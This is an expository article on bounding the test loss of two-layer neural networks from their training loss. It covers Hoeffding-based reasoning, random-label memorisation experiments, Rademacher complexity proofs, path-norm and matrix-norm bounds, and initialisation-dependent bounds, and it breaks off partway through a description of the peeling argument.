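# Bounding a neural network's test loss from its training loss: norm-based and stability-based arguments for two-layer networks

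## Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to do well on examples it was not trained on. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on a set of known examples are close to the correct ones, but low error on these examples does not guarantee low error on new ones. Statistical learning theory provides bounds, which limit how far the error on new examples can exceed the error on the training examples. One family of bounds depends on the size of the trained weights. Another depends on how much the trained network changes when a single training example is replaced. Both are easiest to follow for networks with one hidden layer.

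### Definitions

An example is a pair $(x, y)$: an input, such as a photo, and the correct output, such as the name of the object in it. A training set $S$ holds $n$ examples, and $n$ is the sample size. The theory assumes that all of them are independent draws from one probability distribution $D$. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad the output $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. Two averages of this number matter:

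$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

The first is the training loss, or empirical risk. The second is the test loss, or population risk: the expected loss on a fresh example from $D$. The generalisation gap is $L_D(f) - L_S(f)$, so by definition

$$\text{test loss} = \text{training loss} + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

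We can compute the training loss from the training data, so the gap is the unknown part of the test loss. A small gap doesn't by itself imply a low test loss, since a network that ignores its input and guesses has a gap near zero but a high test loss. "Generalization error" sometimes means the gap, but *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses it for the error on new examples.

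A two-layer network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, and $m$ is its width. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write it as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \sigma(w_r^\top x).$$

Neuron $r$ takes a weighted sum of the input using its weight vector $w_r$, then applies the activation function $\sigma$, here the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output weights $a_r$ combine the results. The two layers are the two sets of weights. Arora and colleagues start from random weights, hold the $a_r$ fixed at plus or minus one, and train the $w_r$ by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest.

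### Four loss functions

In two-class classification, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The network predicts the sign of $f(x)$, so the margin $z = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. Four losses appear often in the theory.

| Loss | Formula | Bounded | Lipschitz | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if $z < 0$, else 0 | yes, by 1 | no | no |
| Ramp, with threshold $\theta$ | 1 if $z < 0$; $1 - z/\theta$ from 0 to $\theta$; 0 beyond | yes, by 1 | yes, constant $1/\theta$ | no |
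| Logistic | $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$ | no | yes, constant 1 | yes, constant 1/4 |
| Squared | $\tfrac12 (f(x) - y)^2$ | no | no | yes, constant 1 |

A bounded loss never exceeds a fixed number $b$. A Lipschitz loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the network's output, so bounding the change in the output also bounds the change in the loss. The slope of a smooth loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the output. The squared loss is not Lipschitz because its slope equals the prediction error, which can be arbitrarily large. The appendix of *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) gives short derivations of the constants for the logistic and squared losses.

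People usually care about the zero-one loss, since its average is the error rate. But gradient descent can't train on it, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Practitioners therefore train on the logistic or squared loss and report the error rate. A wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the error rate is at most about 1.44 times the average logistic loss.

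The ramp loss is used mainly in proofs. It is Lipschitz and, as *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) describes, it lies between the zero-one loss and a stricter version that also counts every margin below $\theta$ as a mistake. The test error rate is therefore at most the fraction of training examples with margin below $\theta$, plus the gap between the test and training ramp losses. Reducing $\theta$ can lower that fraction, but it increases the Lipschitz constant.

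### One network, fixed in advance

Suppose someone fixes the weights of a network before seeing any of the $n$ examples. Its losses on those examples are then $n$ independent random numbers, each with expected value $L_D(f)$, and $L_S(f)$ is their average. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average falls short of its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the examples,

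$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root gives a margin of about 0.012. A fixed classifier that errs on 2% of such a sample errs on at most 3.2% of the whole distribution, and this conclusion fails for at most one sample in twenty. For a loss between 0 and $b$, the margin is $0.012b$. The formula does not involve any property of the network, such as its width or weights. The margin shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. Halving it takes four times as many examples, and cutting it a hundredfold takes ten thousand times as many (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021).

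To use a held-out test set, the developer sets some examples aside, trains on the rest, and measures the loss on the ones set aside. Training never used those examples, so the trained network can be treated as fixed before they were drawn. With 10,000 held-out examples, the one-sided 95% margin is again 0.012 for any network, however it was trained on the rest.

Testing on held-out data is hard to beat for certifying one finished network, but it uses up labelled examples that could have gone into training. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also objects that a good score on held-out data confirms that the network generalises without explaining why. A bound computed from the training data and the training procedure might explain why.

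### Why the same step fails for a trained network

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a trained network's training loss, because the network's weights depend on the training examples. For each fixed network, the inequality allows a small set of unlucky samples on which the network's loss is well below its test loss. Different networks have different unlucky samples. Training searches for a network with a low loss on the given sample, which makes it more likely to find one for which that sample is unlucky. As the thesis notes, the inequality does not even rule out that every sample is unlucky for the network trained on it.

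A lookup table is an extreme example of this failure. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines a model that stores the training examples, returns the stored answer for any input in the table, and returns one default answer for everything else. Its training loss is the lowest possible. With ten equally common classes and inputs that practically never repeat, its error rate on new examples is 90%. Misapplying Hoeffding's inequality to 10,000 memorised examples would give an upper bound of 1.2% on that error rate.

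Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. Their construction projects the inputs onto a single direction, given by $d$ weights and chosen so that the $n$ projections are all different. It then sorts the projections and places one neuron's threshold just below each, so that the first input activates only the first neuron, the second input only the first two, and so on. The $n$ output weights can therefore be set in order, each fitting one more input without changing the outputs on the earlier ones.

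Even if a network that memorises the training data exists, training may not find it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels no longer depended on the images, and trained with stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent that uses a few examples at each step). They kept the training settings from the true labels and switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, along with the other usual safeguards against overfitting.

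The models included a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons and 1,209,866 weights. It reached 100% training accuracy and 50.51% test accuracy with the true labels, and 99.34% training accuracy and 10.61% test accuracy, about the level of guessing, with random labels. A larger convolutional network, a small version of Inception, reached 100% training accuracy with both sets of labels, but its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the experimenters had scrambled or replaced with noise. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, the test error rose steadily with the fraction randomised.

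The two-layer runs had the same width, sample size and training settings, and nearly the same training error, but the gap between training and test error rates was about 49 percentage points in one run and 89 in the other. A bound that depends only on those shared quantities must hold for both runs, so it cannot be below roughly 0.89, which is too loose to explain the first run. A tighter bound must depend on something that differs between the runs, such as the trained weights or some property of the labels. The 49-point gap also shows that this network was a mediocre classifier of photographs.

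Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets the experiment similarly: it does not rule out that deep networks generalise well on real labels, but it shows that bounds based on the architecture alone are too weak to explain why.

### Two ways to repair the argument

One repair is to prove a bound that holds simultaneously for every network the training could return, so that it holds for the one training does return. For a finite list of $M$ candidates, fixed before anyone draws the sample, the chance that the bound fails for at least one candidate is at most the sum of the individual chances, and the margin becomes $\sqrt{(\ln M + \ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. A million candidates on 10,000 examples raise it from 0.012 to only 0.029. Real-valued weights make the list infinite, so its richness has to be measured by something other than a count. The classical measure, the number of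 weights $p$, gives a bound on the gap of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. For the 512-neuron network on CIFAR-10 that is about 4.9 before constants, which theorists call vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Norm-based bounds instead restrict the list to networks with small weights and measure its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions on the list can match random plus and minus signs.

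The other repair looks at the training procedure instead of the list. A procedure is stable if replacing any one training example barely changes the trained network. The loss on an example is then about the same whether or not that example was in the training set, so the training loss is a good estimate of the test loss. The lookup table is extremely unstable, because removing one example usually raises the loss at that example from zero to the maximum. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) contrasts the two repairs as considering the size of the space to be searched and how the algorithm searches it. It traces the stability idea to work in the late 1970s on nearest-neighbour methods, whose complexity grows with the data.

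Random labels are a problem for crude versions of both kinds of bound. Networks with a given architecture can match random labels almost perfectly, so the Rademacher complexity of the set of all such networks is close to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues add that uniform stability, the strictest form of the stability condition, does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for true and random labels. A successful bound of either kind therefore has to use some property of the data.

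### Which network, which samples, which distribution

A bound is algorithm-dependent if it holds for the network that a given training procedure returns and uses properties of that procedure, such as its step size or the number of steps. Stability bounds are algorithm-dependent by construction. A norm-based bound becomes algorithm-dependent when combined with a proof that gradient descent keeps the weights small. Arora and colleagues argue that theorists must use algorithm-dependent bounds when training includes no explicit penalty on complexity, because the set of all networks it could in principle return is far too rich.

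Bounds also differ in whether they hold in expectation or with high probability. A bound in expectation limits the average gap over all possible training sets, while a bound with high probability limits the gap for all but a fraction $\delta$ of them. The second kind is more useful to someone who trains one network on one dataset, because an expected test loss of 0.01 is compatible with a test loss of 0.1 on up to one training set in ten. Under Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% only increases the margin from 0.012 to 0.019. Bounds in expectation are usually easier to prove, especially from stability. Zhao shows that the expected gap equals an average change in loss when a single training example is replaced, but notes that this identity does not immediately give a statement about any particular sample.

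All of this assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* gives the example of a program that recognises car models in photos. Photos taken near a Tesla dealership contain too many Teslas, and photos taken in Italy may work as training data for Rome or Milan but not for Tokyo. Examples can also depend on each other. If 10,000 photos consist of ten near-copies each of 1,000 cars, they carry little more information than 1,000 photos, and the correct margin is closer to 0.039 than to 0.012.

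If the distribution shifts after training, the bounds still hold for the old distribution but not for the new one. Suppose that 5% of the photos a network classifies in use show car models newer than any in the training data. The network may get all of those wrong, so its error rate can exceed the bound by up to 0.05, and training on more old photos would not reduce this excess. Sometimes the network itself causes the shift, as when a recommender system changes what its users click on. A held-out set from the old distribution has the same limitation as the bounds, and neither covers inputs that an adversary chooses to make the network fail.

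## Norm-based bounds: from the size of the weights to a bound on the gap

Norm-based bounds rest on an exact definition of Rademacher complexity. Fix the $n$ training inputs and toss a fair coin for each, so that input $i$ receives a random sign $\varepsilon_i = \pm 1$. For a class $F$ of functions, find the function whose outputs agree best with the signs, and average that best agreement over all the coin tosses:

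$$\mathfrak{R}_S(F) = \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon} \sup_{f \in F} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i f(x_i).$$

Here sup means the largest value over the class. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its agreement with random signs averages to zero. A class whose functions output only $+1$ and $-1$ has complexity 1 if it can produce every pattern of signs on the inputs.

### The Rademacher theorem

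Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $b$ and is $G$-Lipschitz in the network's output, and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from $D$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$L_D(f) \le L_S(f) + 2G\,\mathfrak{R}_S(F) + 3b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The theorem requires the class $F$ to be fixed before the sample is drawn, but the training algorithm does not matter. The ramp loss with threshold $\theta$ satisfies the theorem's conditions with $b = 1$ and $G = 1/\theta$. The logistic loss has $G = 1$ but no upper bound $b$, so it needs the extra arguments of a later section.

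### The proof

Let $\Phi(S) = \sup_f\,(L_D(f) - L_S(f))$ be the largest gap in the class. The proof shows that $\Phi(S)$ is close to its average over samples, bounds that average by the complexity of the losses, and then bounds that complexity in terms of the complexity of the network's outputs.

Bounded differences. Swap one training example for another. The loss on that example stays between 0 and $b$, so each training loss moves by at most $b/n$, and so does $\Phi$. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function of independent variables with this property. With probability at least $1 - \delta/2$,

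$$\Phi(S) \le \mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S) + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This step uses the ceiling $b$ and the independence of the examples. Without a ceiling, one extreme example could move the worst gap by any amount.

Symmetrisation. Imagine a second sample $S'$ of $n$ fresh examples $z_i'$ next to the real examples $z_i$. The test loss of $f$ is its expected training loss on $S'$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S) \le \mathbb{E} \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell(f, z_i') - \ell(f, z_i)\big].$$

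The two examples $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them flips the sign of the $i$-th bracket without changing any probabilities. We can therefore multiply every bracket by a random sign $\varepsilon_i$ without changing the expectation. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values, so the expression is at most the sum of two equal terms, one for $S$ and one for $S'$. Each term is the expected Rademacher complexity of the class $\ell \circ F$ of losses, so the average worst gap is at most twice that complexity. This argument uses only the fact that the examples are independent and identically distributed, and does not involve $b$ or $G$.

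The theorem uses the complexity on the actual sample instead of its expectation, because we can compute or bound it from the training inputs. Swapping one example also changes this complexity by at most $b/n$. Applying McDiarmid's inequality a second time, with the other half of $\delta$, adds $2b\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, for a total of $3b\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

Contraction. It remains to get from losses to outputs. Hold all the signs fixed except $\varepsilon_i$, and write $A(f)$ for the rest of the sum. Averaging over the two values of $\varepsilon_i$ gives

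$$\tfrac12 \sup_{f,\,g \in F} \big[A(f) + A(g) + \ell(f(x_i), y_i) - \ell(g(x_i), y_i)\big].$$

The two losses differ by at most $G\,|f(x_i) - g(x_i)|$. Exchanging $f$ and $g$ leaves $A(f) + A(g)$ the same, so we may drop the absolute value. The result is the same as if $G f(x_i)$ had replaced the loss on example $i$. Repeating this for each example gives $\mathfrak{R}_S(\ell \circ F) \le G\,\mathfrak{R}_S(F)$ and completes the proof. This is the only step that uses $G$. It also removes the labels from the complexity, which now depends only on the inputs and the class. The labels affect the bound only through the training loss and through how large the class must be for training to reach that loss.

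*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the bounded-differences and symmetrisation steps in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks each line by computer. The theorem covers losses between $-b$ and $b$ and gaps in either direction. The gap exceeds twice the expected Rademacher complexity by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-nt^2/(2b^2)}$. The exponent is a quarter of the one above because the losses span an interval twice as wide.

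The formal proof also needed a condition that textbooks usually leave unstated. A class of networks with real-valued weights is uncountable, and the largest gap over an uncountable class may not be a well-defined random variable. Sonoda and colleagues first proved the theorem for countable classes, then extended it to classes in which a countable set of weight settings comes arbitrarily close to every other setting and the loss varies continuously with the weights. Two-layer ReLU networks meet both conditions with the ramp loss, but they fail the second with the zero-one loss because it is discontinuous.

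### Two-layer ReLU networks with a small path norm

To use the theorem we need a class of networks with low complexity. Write the network as $f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} v_r\, \sigma(w_r^\top x)$, where the output weight $v_r$ has absorbed the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$. Its path norm is

$$\kappa = \sum_{r=1}^{m} |v_r|\, \|w_r\|,$$

where $\|w_r\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the weight vector. Let $F_\kappa$ be the class of all two-layer ReLU networks, of any width, with path norm at most $\kappa$.

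The ReLU satisfies $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for every $c \ge 0$. We can therefore move the length of each weight vector out of the neuron and into its output weight. With $u_r = w_r / \|w_r\|$, a vector of length 1,

$$v_r\, \sigma(w_r^\top x) = v_r \|w_r\|\, \sigma(u_r^\top x).$$

The network's agreement with the random signs then becomes a weighted sum over neurons:

$$\sum_{i} \varepsilon_i f(x_i) = \sum_{r} v_r \|w_r\| \Big(\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, \sigma(u_r^\top x_i)\Big) \le \kappa \cdot \sup_{\|u\| \le 1} \Big|\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, \sigma(u^\top x_i)\Big|.$$

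The absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most $\kappa$, so the sum cannot exceed $\kappa$ times the score of the best single neuron. This bound does not depend on the width, so a million neurons with total weight $\kappa$ can match random signs no better than the best single neuron with weight $\kappa$.

A single neuron is easy to handle. Removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2, because the sum is as likely to be large and negative as large and positive. Contraction removes the ReLU, which is Lipschitz with constant 1. What remains is a linear function:

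$$\mathbb{E} \sup_{\|u\| \le 1} u^\top \sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i = \mathbb{E}\, \Big\|\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i\Big\| \le \Big(\sum_i \|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The last inequality holds because the products $\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j$ average to zero for $i \ne j$, which leaves only the squared lengths. Altogether,

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(F_\kappa) \le \frac{2\kappa}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

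which equals $2\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ when every input has length 1. Adding $n$ vectors of length 1 with random signs gives a vector of length about $\sqrt{n}$, not $n$, and this is where the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$ comes from.

The same inequality shows why random labels do not defeat this argument. If networks of path norm $\kappa$ could fit every pattern of random labels on $n$ inputs of length 1, with margin at least 1 on each, their complexity would be at least 1, so $\kappa$ would have to be at least $\sqrt{n}/2$. For 13,007 examples that is about 57. Networks with a path norm well below 57 may fit the true labels, but they could not fit every labeling with this margin. The path norm can therefore distinguish networks that fit true labels from those that fit arbitrary ones, even when they have the same number of weights.

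*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) introduced the path norm and complexity bounds based on it. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (Li, Ma and Wu, 2020) states a version for inputs whose coordinates all lie between $-1$ and 1. It measures each weight vector by the sum of the absolute values of its entries and gives a complexity of at most $2\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(2d+2)/n}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers, $\sqrt{2\ln(2d+2)}$ is about 4.2, while the image's Euclidean length can be as large as 55, so this version can be better for long inputs. But the sum of the absolute values of a weight vector's entries can also be up to 55 times its Euclidean length, so which version is better depends on the weights.

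Other activations lack the scaling property. Li and colleagues approximate the activation itself by a small ReLU network and apply the ReLU bound to the combined network. This multiplies the bound by a constant that depends on the activation (1.5 for the sigmoid, about 2.7 for the GELU) and adds the sum of the $|v_r|$ to the path norm. The added sum has little effect on the bound for narrow networks but can loosen it for wide ones. If each output weight has size $1/\sqrt{m}$, as in much of the theory, the sum equals $\sqrt{m}$.

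### Using a norm measured after training

The theorem needs a class fixed in advance, but the path norm of the trained network is unknown until training ends. A union over norm levels solves this. Take the classes with path norm at most $1, 2, 3$ and so on, and allow the bound for level $k$ to fail with probability $\delta/(k(k+1))$. These probabilities add up to exactly $\delta$, so with probability $1-\delta$ the bounds at all levels hold together. After training, measure the path norm and read off the bound for the lowest level that contains the network. Since that level is at most $\kappa + 1$, the result for the ramp loss with threshold 1 is

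$$L_D - L_S \le \frac{4(\kappa+1)}{n}\Big(\sum_i \|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2(\kappa+1)(\kappa+2)/\delta\big)}{2n}}.$$

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) uses this formula as the standard path-norm bound. For inputs of length 1, $n = 13{,}007$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a trained network with path norm 5 has a complexity term of $24/\sqrt{13{,}007} \approx 0.21$ and a confidence term of 0.05. Its test ramp loss, and therefore its test error rate, is at most its training ramp loss plus 0.26. Fixing the limit of 5 before training would have reduced the 0.26 to 0.21, so the union over levels adds 0.05.

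With path norm 30, the complexity term alone is 1.09, so the bound is vacuous. The term crosses 1 at a path norm of about 27.5. More data would lower it, but the number of examples needed to keep it at a given value grows as the square of the norm. Bringing the term for path norm 30 down to 0.21 takes about 347,000 examples, nearly 27 times as many.

Only the ratio of path norm to margin matters in such comparisons. Doubling every output weight changes no prediction but doubles both the path norm and all the margins. For a network with path norm 30 and margins mostly above 10, we can use a ramp with threshold $\theta = 10$, which divides the complexity term by 10.

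A bound that uses the norm of the trained network does not determine how large that norm will be. E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, call such bounds a posteriori, a term from numerical analysis, whereas an a priori bound depends on the function to be learned. They add a penalty proportional to the path norm to the training loss, and they clip the network's output to the interval from 0 to 1, which makes the squared loss bounded and Lipschitz. If the target function has a representation by neurons with total weight $\gamma$, some network of width $m$ approximates it with squared error at most $3\gamma^2/m$ and has path norm at most $2\gamma$. The minimiser of the penalised loss then has a test loss of order $1/m + \ln n\,\sqrt{\ln d/n}$, with constants that depend on $\gamma$. Increasing the width only tightens this bound, because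 it improves the approximation without adding to the estimation error. The result applies to the exact minimiser, not necessarily to the network that gradient descent finds.

E and colleagues tested the idea on a target made of a single ReLU neuron, which has total weight 1 in any dimension. They estimated the exponent with which the test loss falls as the sample grows. For two-layer networks, the exponent was 1.18 in 10 dimensions, 1.23 in 100 and 1.02 in 1,000. For a kernel method, which combines a fixed set of neurons and trains only their output weights, the corresponding exponents were 0.50, 0.35 and 0.14. A fixed set needs very large output weights to approximate a neuron outside it, whereas training the hidden layer can move a neuron to the right place and keep the path norm small.

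### Frobenius norm and spectral norm

Many bounds use norms of the matrix $W$, whose rows are the weight vectors $w_r$, instead of the path norm. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm and can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt{\min(m,d)}$.

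By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path norm is at most $\|v\|\,\|W\|_F$, so the path-norm bound gives a Frobenius bound that does not depend on the width. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's output weight by a positive number and dividing its input weights by the same number changes neither the function nor the path norm. The smallest product $\|v\|\,\|W\|_F$ that such rescaling can reach is the path norm. A network with badly balanced layers has a much larger product. For example, if all output weights are $1/\sqrt{m}$ and only one neuron has non-zero input weights, the product is $\sqrt{m}$ times the path norm.

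Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, derive a Frobenius bound directly, by a reduction that also works layer by layer in deep networks. With the signs fixed, the squared length of the vector $\sum_i \varepsilon_i \sigma(W x_i)$ is a weighted sum over neurons in which neuron $r$ has coefficient $\|w_r\|^2$. A limit on the Frobenius norm limits the sum of these coefficients, so the length is largest when only one neuron has nonzero weights. For two layers and inputs of length 1, their bound on the complexity is about $2.67\,\|v\|\,\|W\|_F/\sqrt{n}$, which is slightly weaker than the path-norm bound, where the constant is 2.

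Both arguments rely on the scaling property of the ReLU. In *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) proved that a limit on the Frobenius norm is enough for any Lipschitz activation that is zero at zero, even without this property. If $P$ is the product of the limits on $\|v\|$, $\|W\|_F$ and the length of the inputs, about $P^2/\tau^2$ examples reduce the Rademacher complexity to $\tau$, up to logarithmic factors in the sample size.

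The smaller spectral norm can replace the Frobenius norm for linear networks, but Vardi and colleagues showed that it cannot for ReLU networks, because an activation function can undo the cancellations that keep the spectral norm small. Take an $m \times m$ matrix whose entries are $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random. Its spectral norm is about 2 at any width, because the signs in different rows are independent. Taking the absolute value of each entry, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute as $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z)$, makes every entry $1/\sqrt{m}$ and raises the spectral norm to $\sqrt{m}$.

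Let the random matrix be the hidden weights of a network, let the inputs be the $m$ vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and let all output weights be $1/\sqrt{m}$. Without an activation, the squares of the $m$ outputs add up to at most about 4, so most outputs are tiny. With the absolute value as the activation, every output is 1. The Frobenius norm of the random matrix is $\sqrt{m}$, so a Frobenius bound allows for outputs this large and a spectral bound does not.

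Their lower bound uses shattering to make the failure precise. A class shatters a set of points with margin $\tau$ if, for every way of marking the points yes or no, some network in the class outputs at least $\tau$ above a common threshold on the yes points and at least $\tau$ below it on the no points. In the worst case, learning a class that shatters $N$ points takes at least on the order of $N$ examples. If the product $P$ uses the spectral norm instead of the Frobenius norm, two-layer ReLU networks can shatter on the order of $mP^2/\tau^2$ points, provided the inputs have enough dimensions, so the required sample size grows in proportion to the width. Golowich and colleagues had already found a lower bound on Rademacher complexity that grows as $\sqrt{m}$ under spectral control, but for networks with many outputs. The shattering result is stronger because it also applies to bounded losses.

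There are two settings in which the spectral norm is enough:

- Very smooth activations. If the activation is a power series, the complexity depends on the spectral norm through the same series with all its coefficients made positive. For a polynomial this grows like a power of the spectral norm. For a smoothed version of the ReLU, with a parameter that controls how sharp the bend is, it grows exponentially. When the spectral norm times the input length is 2, the formula gives a factor of about 124 for sharpness 1 and about 40 million for sharpness 2. The guarantee thus disappears as the activation approaches the ReLU.
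- Convolutional layers, in which every neuron applies the same small filter to a different patch of the input. The spectral norm of $W$ is at least the length of the filter, so limiting it limits the weights that all neurons share. The required sample is then proportional to the largest number of patches that contain any one input coordinate, which is 1 if the patches do not overlap.

### Measuring the weights from where training started

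All of these norms measure weights from zero, but gradient descent starts from random weights, and in a wide network those weights alone can make the bound vacuous. Suppose each hidden weight starts with variance $2/d$ and each output weight with variance $2/m$, a common form of Kaiming initialisation. Each $w_r$ then has length about $\sqrt{2}$, and the path norm is about $1.6\sqrt{m}$ before training. With 13,007 inputs of length 1, the standard bound exceeds 1 once the width passes about 300. At a width of $2^{18} = 262{,}144$, the path norm is about 820 and the complexity term is about 29.

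Trained weights often end up close to where they started, for reasons given in the next section. This suggests replacing $\|w_r\|$ by $\|w_r - w_r^{(0)}\|$, the distance from initialisation. For a linear function $w^\top x$, the replacement adds no extra term to the bound, because the starting vector contributes the same amount $\sum_i \varepsilon_i\, x_i^\top w^{(0)}$ to every function in the class, and that amount averages to zero over the signs $\varepsilon_i$.

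The starting point matters much more for matrices. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) shows this for functions $f(Wx)$, where $f$ is any fixed Lipschitz function of all the hidden values together. If $W$ starts at zero and moves a limited Frobenius distance, one finite sample size is enough for every width, though it is exponential in the square of the distance. If $W$ starts at a non-zero matrix $W_0$, no finite sample size is enough for all widths, even when $W_0$ has a very small spectral norm.

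The construction uses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and a starting matrix $W_0$ such that $W_0 x_i$ encodes the index $i$. Moving from $W_0$ to a matrix $W$ at distance at most 1 adds to every $W_0 x_i$ a code for the whole list of desired answers. The fixed function $f$ decodes the index and the list and returns the $i$-th answer, so the class shatters any number of points.

An ordinary two-layer network has less freedom, because it applies the same activation to each neuron separately and adds up the results. For such networks, Magen and Shamir prove a bound that depends on the Frobenius distance from $W_0$ but not on the width or input dimension. The bound requires a smooth activation, which excludes the ReLU. It also depends on the spectral norm of $W_0$. Some such dependence is unavoidable, because even with the identity activation and the hidden weights fixed at $W_0$, varying the output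 weights produces every linear function whose weight vector has length up to $\|W_0\|$.

A variant of the lookup construction with a convex loss gives a problem where some matrices near $W_0$ have training and test losses that are far apart at any sample size, if the dimensions are large enough. But after one pass over $n$ examples, stochastic gradient descent on this problem reaches an expected test loss within $BG/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the allowed distance. A bound that holds for every network in a class can therefore stay large on a problem where a particular training procedure succeeds.

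### A path norm measured from initialisation

In April 2026 Lei and Xie proved a bound that combines the path norm with the distance from initialisation and holds for every Lipschitz activation, including the ReLU. They define

$$\kappa_0 = \sum_{r=1}^{m} |v_r|\, \|w_r - w_r^{(0)}\|.$$

The output weights are still measured from zero, because earlier experiments had found that for this layer the norm and the distance from initialisation are nearly the same. Consider the class of networks with $\|v\| \le R_V$ and with $\kappa_0$ at most some limit $K$. For one output and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1, its complexity is at most

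$$\frac{R_V}{n}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(x_i^\top w_r^{(0)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2} + K\left[\frac{2+\sqrt5}{n}\Big(\sum_i \|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2} + \frac{c_m}{n}\Big\|\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big\|^{1/2}\right].$$

The $R_V$ term is the complexity of a network whose hidden layer stays at its starting weights. Only the output weights vary, so the network is a linear function of the starting neurons' outputs, and the linear calculation from the path-norm proof applies. The $K$ term covers the complexity added by the hidden layer's movement. It depends on the width only through $c_m$, which grows like the square root of $\ln m$. If the norms involved are about 2, $c_m$ is about 8 for 64 neurons and about 11.6 for 262,144.

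Lei and Xie argue that the frozen-layer part does not grow with the width either, if the weights start from Kaiming initialisation. Whether this holds depends on which form of Kaiming initialisation is used. For a ReLU network and an input of length 1, the sum over neurons is about $m/2$ times the variance of a starting hidden weight. If the variance is $2/m$, the sum is about 1 at every width. If the variance is $2/d$, the sum is about $m/d$. With $d = 1{,}024$, this reaches 256 at the largest width in their experiments, which makes the frozen-layer part 16 times larger than with a variance of $2/m$.

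The difficulty in the proof is that the scaling trick no longer works. Moving a ReLU neuron twice as far from a non-zero starting point does not double the change in its output. Lei and Xie get around this by peeling, which means sorting the neurons by how far they have moved:

1. Subtract the starting network's hidden values, so that only the changes $\sigma(w_r^\top x) - \sigma(w_r^{(0)\top} x)$ remain.
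2. Choose a small distance $a$. Treat all neurons that moved by at most $a$ together, using the limit on the output weights and an inequality for the variance of their combined score.
3. Put each remaining neuron into a shell by distance: between $a$ and $2a$, between $2a$ and $4a$, and so on.
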